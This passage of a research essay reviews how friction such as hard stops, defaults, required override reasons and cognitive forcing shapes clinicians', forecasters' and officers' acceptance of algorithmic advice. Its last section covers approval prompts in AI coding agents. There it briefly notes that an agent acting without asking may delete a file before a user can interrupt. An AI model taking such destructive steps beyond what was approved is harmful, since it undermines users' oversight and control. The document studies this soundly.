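Some staff found ways around the block. At one hospital, doctors had to state the aim of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. They avoided the template, and the share of notes that stated the aim did not increase. In another study, users were suspected of entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop, as the bank's loan officers did with their customers' debts. In a third, doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when that produced contradictory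 records. A false entry may do more damage in a hospital than an open override, because the next doctor may rely on it when choosing a treatment.

Users accepted hard stops more readily when designers involved them, responded quickly to complaints and kept the stops rare. Powers and colleagues warn that untested designs are more likely to have unintended consequences.

### Generic drugs unless the doctor ticks a box

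A default can change what doctors order without blocking any option. Generic drugs contain the same active ingredient as brand-name drugs and usually cost much less, but doctors often order a brand out of habit. The University of Pennsylvania's health system tried two ways to change that habit.

The earlier redesign changed the search screen so that a doctor who searched for a brand saw only generic equivalents and had to click another tab to find the brand. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (Patel and colleagues, 2016) reports that generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points. The effect varied by drug. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* lists increases of 10.5 points for beta blockers and 4 points for statins, and no clear change for drugs that reduce stomach acid.

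In November 2014 Penn Medicine added a box labelled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen. If the doctor left it empty, the patient got the generic. Penn Medicine reports that the share of generic prescriptions rose from 75% to over 98% across ten common conditions, and that the effect was still there two and a half years later. Unlike the antibiotic prompt, whose effect did not last, the box was never removed.

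Both designs cost a determined doctor about one click, so the difference in effort can't explain why the second did so much more. What differed was the result of paying no attention. After the search screen changed, a doctor still had to choose something, and one who wanted a brand went looking for it. With the checkbox, a doctor could type the brand name from habit, and the pharmacy would dispense the generic unless she objected. The default therefore caught all the prescriptions for which the doctor had no real preference. (The two studies also covered different doctors and drugs, and the second had no control group, though a sudden jump of 23 points is hard to explain otherwise.)

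Some evidence suggests that doctors ticked the box for a reason. They ticked it for about 2% of prescriptions for most drugs, but for 22% of those for the thyroid drug Synthroid. Penn Medicine says that Synthroid is known to differ from its generic version in hormone levels. Overrides were therefore more common where there was a medical argument for the brand, though some doctors may also have been responding to patients who were used to Synthroid.

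*Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* (2025) reports that a new default increased the share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days from 70.7% to 91.7%. Hispanic patients had been 19.9 percentage points less likely than white patients to get a 90-day supply, and the new default reduced that gap to 6.9 points. Presumably, doctors had been making small, half-conscious judgements about who should get a longer supply, and the default replaced most of them.

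A default of ten tablets for opioid painkillers had much less effect. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (2021), a trial at 36 sites, the default raised the share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points, and patients' use of health services did not change significantly. Doctors probably had firmer views about how many painkillers a patient needed than about whether a statin prescription should last one month or three.

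### Palliative care unless the doctor objects

Palliative care relieves the symptoms and stress of a serious illness, and patients can have it alongside other treatment. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) tested a default order for palliative care consultations at 11 US hospitals. The patients were 65 or older and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The hospitals all started with usual care, in which a doctor had to order the consultation, and switched at different times to a system that ordered it unless a doctor cancelled.

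Among 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days, 43.9% had a consultation under the default, compared with 16.6% under usual care. Consultations also happened about a day earlier under the default. Doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders, according to the National Institute on Aging, which helped fund the trial.

So nearly half of the patients apparently kept the order but never saw a palliative care team. The trial did not require hospitals to hire more palliative staff, and HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* suggests that a lack of staff may explain the gap. An override rate below 10% therefore doesn't mean that the recommended action happened in over 90% of cases.

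The default did not shorten hospital stays, which was the trial's main outcome. Patients under the default had 40% higher odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order and 30% higher odds of going to a hospice than those under usual care. The share who died in hospital was similar (4.7% under the default and 4.2% under usual care). Courtright and colleagues count the changes in end-of-life care as improvements, which is correct if the patients wanted them.

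HealthDay also reports that stays were almost 10% shorter among patients who got a consultation because of the default. Even if that is right, only 27 more patients in every 100 got a consultation because of the default, so the average stay across all patients would fall by less than 3%, a difference the trial could easily have failed to detect.

### A default and a reason together

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, combined a default with a request for a reason. They randomly assigned 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee to usual care or the new procedure. Each week, an algorithm that did not learn from data scored patients with advanced lung or digestive cancers by adding up weighted points for risk factors taken from national guidelines.

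At the clinics with the new procedure, the cancer doctor got a message explaining why the patient qualified. The doctor could opt out by replying within 48 hours and was asked to give a reason for doing so. If the doctor didn't opt out, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a visit.

| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the algorithm and confirmed by a staff member | 296 |
| Doctor did not opt out | 265 (89.5%) |
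| Patient agreed to a visit | 166 |
| Visit took place within 12 weeks | 130 (43.9%) |

At the usual-care clinics, 22 of 266 patients (8.3%) had a visit. Of the patients who died during the trial, 6.5% at the clinics with the default had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks of life, compared with 16.1% at the usual-care clinics. Late chemotherapy often brings side effects and little benefit, but the difference comes from only 20 patients and is borderline statistically significant. Quality of life, survival and late referral to a hospice did not clearly differ between the two groups of clinics.

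Doctors gave specific reasons for opting out. The most common were that the patient's symptoms or physical condition did not justify a referral (12 cases), that the patient would have difficulty attending (7), and that it was too early (7). However, the patients whose doctors opted out did not differ meaningfully from the others on the characteristics that the researchers compared. The doctors may have known something that was not in those data, or they may have differed in how they felt about palliative care.

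The trial can't show what asking for a reason added, because every clinic that had the default also asked for a reason. Doctors opted out for 10.5% of patients. Doctors in Courtright and colleagues' trial cancelled orders about as often, apparently without having to give a reason, judging by the published summary. The patients and settings were very different, but the similar rates give no sign that asking for a reason deterred many overrides once the default was in place.

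Some of the doctors who did not opt out may never have read the message, since silence for 48 hours counted as consent. That would be worrying in a court or a benefits office, but it did less harm here because a staff member had already checked the score against the patient's chart and the patient could still refuse, as many did.

A preselected order without such checks can lead to mistakes. In the study of the kidney-disease alert, doctors signed a preselected drug order only about a third of the time. But one patient later found losartan, a blood-pressure drug the patient had never taken, on a list of medicines. The doctor replied that there had been a misunderstanding and the order dated from the last visit.

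### Recommendations from learned models

Studies of machine learning have so far produced less direct evidence on these procedures. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (2025), doctors read descriptions of patients, said whether they would refer each patient to palliative care, and then saw a model's prediction of the risk of death. They changed only 0.7% of their recommendations. The study had no default and no penalty for ignoring the prediction.

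The doctors in the experiment recommended palliative care in 69.9% of cases before they saw any prediction, but only 8.3% of patients at the usual-care clinics in Tennessee had a palliative care visit. The written cases were not the same as the Tennessee patients, but the gap is so wide that most cancer doctors probably agree with referral in principle and don't get round to it. If so, a default works mainly by carrying out what doctors already intended. It might have much less effect, or do more harm, where doctors disagree with the model.

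*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) describes MedGuard, a machine-learning system that looks for mismatches between a patient's drugs and recorded diagnoses. It raised an alert for only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts, a far higher rate than for most rule-based systems. However, the study had no comparison group, and an accepted alert did not always improve the prescription, because a doctor could also accept one by adding a missing diagnosis to the record and leaving the drug unchanged.

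*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned randomised trial in primary care that combines a machine-learning model's estimate of a patient's risk of opioid overdose with prompts in the patient's record. To measure the effect of friction separately, such a trial would need a group of doctors who see the same estimate without the prompts.

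### Why typed reasons worked for antibiotics and not for drug alerts

Clinicians had to explain overrides of both the antibiotic prompt and the drug alerts, but they treated the prompt as a reason to reconsider and the alerts largely as a formality. Free text alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Saudi staff could also type a reason, and most of those who did typed nonsense.

Anyone who opened the patient's record could see the antibiotic note, including colleagues whose opinion the clinician cared about. They could also see if she left the box empty, which amounted to admitting she had no justification. Hardly anyone seems to have read the reasons for overriding drug alerts, since the hospitals would presumably have done something about 1.6 million blanks if they had. Readers also mattered in New Jersey, where prosecutors could appeal when a judge left out the explanation. But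 Meeker and colleagues had no group whose typed reasons stayed private, so their trial can't separate the effect of being seen from the effect of having to type a reason.

The prompts also differed in how often they appeared. The antibiotic trial included 16,959 visits for the relevant infections, or just under four a month for each clinician. At the initial prescribing rate of about 23%, a clinician would have had to justify an antibiotic about once a month. By contrast, doctors in a British trial, *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (2026), saw a median of 28 other alerts on days when the trial's own alert appeared. Not all of those required a reason, but it is hard to give each one much thought, since spending 30 seconds on each would take 14 minutes of the day.

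Whether the time is well spent depends on how often the recommendation is right. Doctors changed an order after about one in 95 of the allergy alerts, so at 30 seconds per alert they would read for 47 minutes to find one worth acting on. With MedGuard, it would take less than a minute. A doctor who has learned that an alert is nearly always irrelevant is sensible to pick the first reason on the list, but she will do the same when the alert is relevant. The antibiotic guideline was right in almost every case, so clinicians who tried to justify an exception usually had nothing convincing to write.

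Each of these differences would predict the same result, so the studies can't show which matters most. The warfarin trials suggest that a rare and important warning isn't enough. Only 55 clinicians triggered the hard stop, an average of three or four times each, and its effect still declined after three months. The alert about warfarin and painkillers also concerned a real danger, but making clinicians respond to it had no effect. Neither required an explanation that colleagues would later see in the patient's record, although the hard stop usually meant talking to a pharmacist.

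For a learned model, accuracy is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because it may vary between groups of patients and change over time. The written reasons can provide an early warning of problems. If clinicians start to give the same stock answer for most overrides, either the model is often wrong in a way they find tedious to explain, or they have stopped reading the recommendations. Checking whether clinicians did what they promised would help to distinguish these explanations. Slight and colleagues had to review charts by hand to find out whether clinicians who answered "will monitor" had done any monitoring, but a hospital's software could check for the promised blood test a week later.

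## Experiments that change the effort of accepting or rejecting advice

Laboratory experiments can separate measures that the Tennessee cancer clinics introduced together, such as a default and a request for reasons, because researchers control what each participant sees. Researchers can also usually check decisions against a known right answer. But the experiments are less realistic, because most participants are students or paid volunteers who work on a task for about an hour, without a supervisor, waiting patients or any risk to their careers.

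### Having to ask before changing a forecast

Many companies use software to forecast sales from past figures, and managers can change the result. Some changes are useful, for example when the software doesn't know about next month's promotion, but many are not. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin) found that four companies adjusted their forecasts excessively. One food company changed 91% of its forecasts (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011, *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*).

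In an earlier experiment with 48 people, reported in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, Goodwin (2000) tested three ways to reduce needless changes to statistical forecasts. In the first, the statistical forecast stood unless participants explicitly asked to change it. In the second, they had to record a reason for each change. In the third, they were asked for the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast. The first two made forecasts more accurate, while the third was less effective.

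People who could adjust freely changed 85% of the forecasts, and their median error was 10%. Those who had to pick a reason from a list changed 35%, with a median error of 3.6%. In a later summary, Goodwin and colleagues wrote that requiring a reason significantly reduced unnecessary changes without making people less likely to make useful ones.

This is the screening effect from the first section: the small effort seems to have put off mainly people with little reason to make a change. But forecasts that nobody touched had a median error of only 2.8%, so by this measure the remaining changes still did slight harm. (A median says little about large improvements in a few unusual months.)

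Having to answer "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" also reduced unnecessary changes. Answering takes one click and leaves no explanation for anyone to read. Some of the benefit of requiring a reason may therefore come from interrupting a habit, and an organisation could get that part without asking for written reasons. Interrupting a habit would not explain the antibiotic trial, where doctors already had to choose to prescribe and the typed reason still made a difference.

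### Blocking small changes

The 2011 experiment tested stronger measures on 130 business students in Sydney, who each forecast a product's sales for 41 months. Nine months had a promotion, which usually called for a change to the forecast. In seven others, the students received rumours from colleagues, which were a poor guide. The remaining 25 months were ordinary.

One group could change forecasts freely. For another, the software blocked small changes, because experience in companies suggests that these mostly waste time. For the last group, the software gave advice. It asked people whether they were sure when they tried to change a forecast for a month without a promotion, and suggested a change when they left a forecast alone before a promotion. They could ignore the advice by clicking a button.

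The shares below combine participants' first attempts with what they did after a block or a warning. Error is the average distance from underlying demand before random noise is added.

| Outcome | Free to change | Small changes blocked | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts changed, ordinary months | 21% | 15% | 16% |
| Forecasts changed, rumour months | 51% | 39% | 39% |
| Forecasts changed, promotion months | 76% | 61% | 88% |
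| Average error, all months | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

The block prevented needless changes, but it also discouraged useful ones and made some bad changes worse. In rumour months, participants responded to two thirds of the blocks by entering a larger change, and 79% of those larger changes reduced accuracy. A rule that allows only large departures from the recommendation can therefore make small mistakes larger. For example, an officer who may raise a risk level only by two steps might do so when one step would have been enough.

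The advice moved participants in the right direction in all three kinds of month, but they rejected it more than 77% of the time when it was to leave the forecast unchanged. Their average error matched that of the group that worked freely. Leaving every forecast alone would have given an error of 22.4%. If participants had changed forecasts only before promotions, and as accurately as the free group did, the error would have been about 20.8%. Even choosing perfectly which forecasts to change would have improved on the free group's error by less than three percentage points.

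Participants thought companies would find the block more acceptable than the advice (average ratings of 3.35 and 2.85 out of 5). Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may have resented having their decisions challenged. Being asked "are you sure?" can feel more like a comment on a person's competence than a block that applies to everyone.

### Asking for reasons to accept

One proposed remedy for one-sided procedures like the Home Office's is to require reasons for accepting recommendations as well as for rejecting them. No published experiment seems to compare the two rules directly. The Sydney experiment comes closest, because its software also questioned people who accepted a forecast that probably needed changing.

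When a promotion was due, participants in that group initially left 22% of the forecasts unchanged. After the message, they changed 48% of these, and 61% of those changes improved accuracy. Making acceptance take more effort can therefore produce useful overrides. But the promotion months were already marked in the software. In a job centre or a court, nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong, so staff would have to explain every acceptance.

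If staff accept 95 of every 100 recommendations, requiring reasons for both acceptances and overrides would produce 20 times as many reasons as requiring them only for overrides. Doctors who faced too many drug alerts chose stock answers, and staff who had to justify every acceptance might do the same. Asking for reasons on a random tenth of acceptances would require much less writing, and staff would not know in advance which ones they would have to justify.

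### Answering for accuracy or for departures

A reviewer may also work differently if she expects to explain herself later. Psychologists have studied this with simulated flights in which a computer aid tells the participant when to act. Skitka describes one such study in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students had to respond to 100 events, and half of the students had an aid that announced most of the events but missed six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students who watched the gauges without an aid.

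The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although they knew that the aid, unlike the gauges, was not always right. Even so, they responded correctly to more events overall than students without the aid (88.7 against 83.7), so making people distrust it altogether would have lost that gain.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, used a similar task and told some students that they would have to account for their work. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not reduce these errors.

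*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a simulated combat task. In it, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, except when they were accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that making professional pilots accountable in a simulated cockpit had no significant effect on their performance. Airline pilots answer for safety every day, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this could just mean that careful pilots feel more accountable.

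In the experiments where accountability helped, people were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, whether or not they followed the aid. Most of the field procedures instead make staff answer for departing from the recommendation. Suppose, in the first section's model, that accountability for accuracy adds 5 points both to the gain from correcting an error and to the loss from introducing one. The caseworker still overrides whenever *p* is above 0.5, but the option to override is now worth 1.8 points a case to her instead of 1.2, so she has more reason to read the file.

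If she instead bears 30 points of extra blame only when an override goes wrong, the option to override is worth 0.25 points a case. That is less than the 0.5 points of effort it takes to read a file, so she stops reading. Both managers hold staff accountable. An audit that samples both accepted and overridden recommendations, and checks only whether the decision was right, is closer to what worked in the laboratory.

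### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they can use the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online volunteers who chose lower-carbohydrate substitutes for an ingredient in pictured meals. A simulated AI suggested answers, some of them wrong. Some volunteers had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

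These volunteers followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who got a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. In an office, these designs might therefore help reviewers who already tend to examine cases and do less for those who don't, even though the latter are the main concern.

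Newer AI tools often produce a long draft instead of one answer, along with a plan of their steps. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 214 people doing AI-assisted writing tasks to four groups. Before deciding whether the draft was ready, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and the fourth did neither.

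The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking both questions gave no clear extra benefit and may have done harm, so adding friction does not reliably make people think more. Participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, so an organisation that chose between the two by surveying its staff would probably have picked the less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues also cite experiments in which people relied on the AI less uncritically when it gave only part of its explanation and they had to work out the rest.

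A fall in overreliance does not show that decisions improved, because people may also start to reject good advice. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and forcing cuts the share of wrong advice that people accept from 60% to 40%. That prevents four mistakes. But if the share of right advice they accept also falls, from 95% to 90%, they lose four correct answers, assuming that anyone who rejects right advice gets the case wrong. The total number of correct decisions is then unchanged, and people have spent more time making them.

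In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, Barot (2024) reviewed the research for the French data protection authority and favours having people form their own judgement before comparing it with the machine's. The review cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which the quality of advice affected doctors' diagnoses whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Barot suggests that the doctors may have been swayed because they had not yet made up their minds, not because they deferred to machines.

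But someone who has committed to an answer can find it hard to change, and Barot warns that people with fixed opinions may reject the machine's suggestion. This may be one reason the risk score changed so few decisions in Douglas County. Whether families benefited from this depends on how accurate the score was.

In another arrangement in the review, the human and the AI decide independently and a third person settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from whom, so the human reviewer is not asked to back down. With supervisor approval, the supervisor usually knows that she is approving a departure from the recommendation. Hiding the source would remove her reason to prefer the answer that is easier to defend, but this arrangement requires a second expert for every disagreement.

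### When overriding costs nothing

Two experiments suggest that people who are free to override algorithmic recommendations often don't do it well, which weakens the case for making overrides easier. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a European Commission study, reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

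Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic one equally often. Without an AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic one turned it into a preference for men. Neither had much influence on their choices, since they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the gap was two grades. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time.

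The experiment suggests that if a requirement to give reasons pushed people towards the recommendation, it would reduce gender bias with the fair AI and increase it with the generic one, although the experiment did not vary the effort of overriding. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for better guidance on when to override. Requiring a written reason does not provide this guidance unless the organisation also explains which reasons are good ones.

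The other experiment took place at ETH Zurich, where 292 students predicted how well people had done in a maths test. They could get help from a statistical model or from other people's estimates, which were almost identical to the model's. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova found that students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Students were also less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, which is the opposite of what a good reviewer would do.

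When students had to accept the recommendation unchanged, 66% preferred the model to the human estimates, and this share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust the recommendation. Making recommendations hard to change could therefore discourage people from using a useful tool, at least when using it is optional, which it usually isn't for probation officers and caseworkers.

### Extra effort only for uncertain cases

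An organisation could also require the extra effort only when the algorithm is unsure. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses *selective friction*, in which a yellow flag warns staff that a prediction is uncertain, and compares it with hiding uncertain predictions so that staff decide those cases unaided. The flag is meant to make staff hesitate before they accept a prediction, and it does not make overriding harder.

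Their measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a model gives an applicant a probability *p* of repaying a loan, the entropy is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 0.5. Flagging every prediction with an entropy of at least 0.9 would cover probabilities between about 32% and 68%.

The threshold is the same for everyone, but people from groups with little data in the system are more likely to be flagged. Suppose that, among applicants the model would accept, the flag appears for 10% of those from well-documented groups and 25% of those from other groups. If loan officers refuse a fifth of these flagged applicants solely because of the flag, they turn away 2% of the well-documented applicants and 5% of the others.

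Officers could in principle use the flag to identify and help good borrowers whom the model had rejected for lack of data. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this happens often. They cite Angelova and colleagues' finding that most overrides do not improve on the algorithm, but that study was of bail judges, not lenders.

Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a flag is easier to defend than hiding the prediction, because everyone goes through the same process and staff keep the information. If flags led to biased overrides, the organisation would have to consider alternatives, such as training staff or requiring reasons for overrides. This is a legal argument, and they did not test the flag on users. A lender could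 learn a lot by comparing how often it refused flagged applicants from each group and how often those it accepted repaid.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

Laboratory tasks end before people get used to a prompt, so they probably overstate how long its effect lasts. The hard stop in Philadelphia was already less effective after three months. The experiments probably also understate the effect of personal risk, since participants could not lose their jobs over a sales forecast. The professionals in the Commission's study earned only about €4 to €6 from the task.

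AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands, offer some evidence from longer use with real consequences. Many ask the user's permission before they act, and don't act if the user doesn't respond. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. They may have been right to, since most commands are harmless, but when users refuse only about one request in 14, it is tempting to stop reading them.

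Users can also let the agent act without asking, which makes approval the default. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users did so in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to watching for problems, although people who keep using an agent may differ from those who give up. This saves effort on harmless steps, but an interruption can come too late if the agent has already deleted a file.
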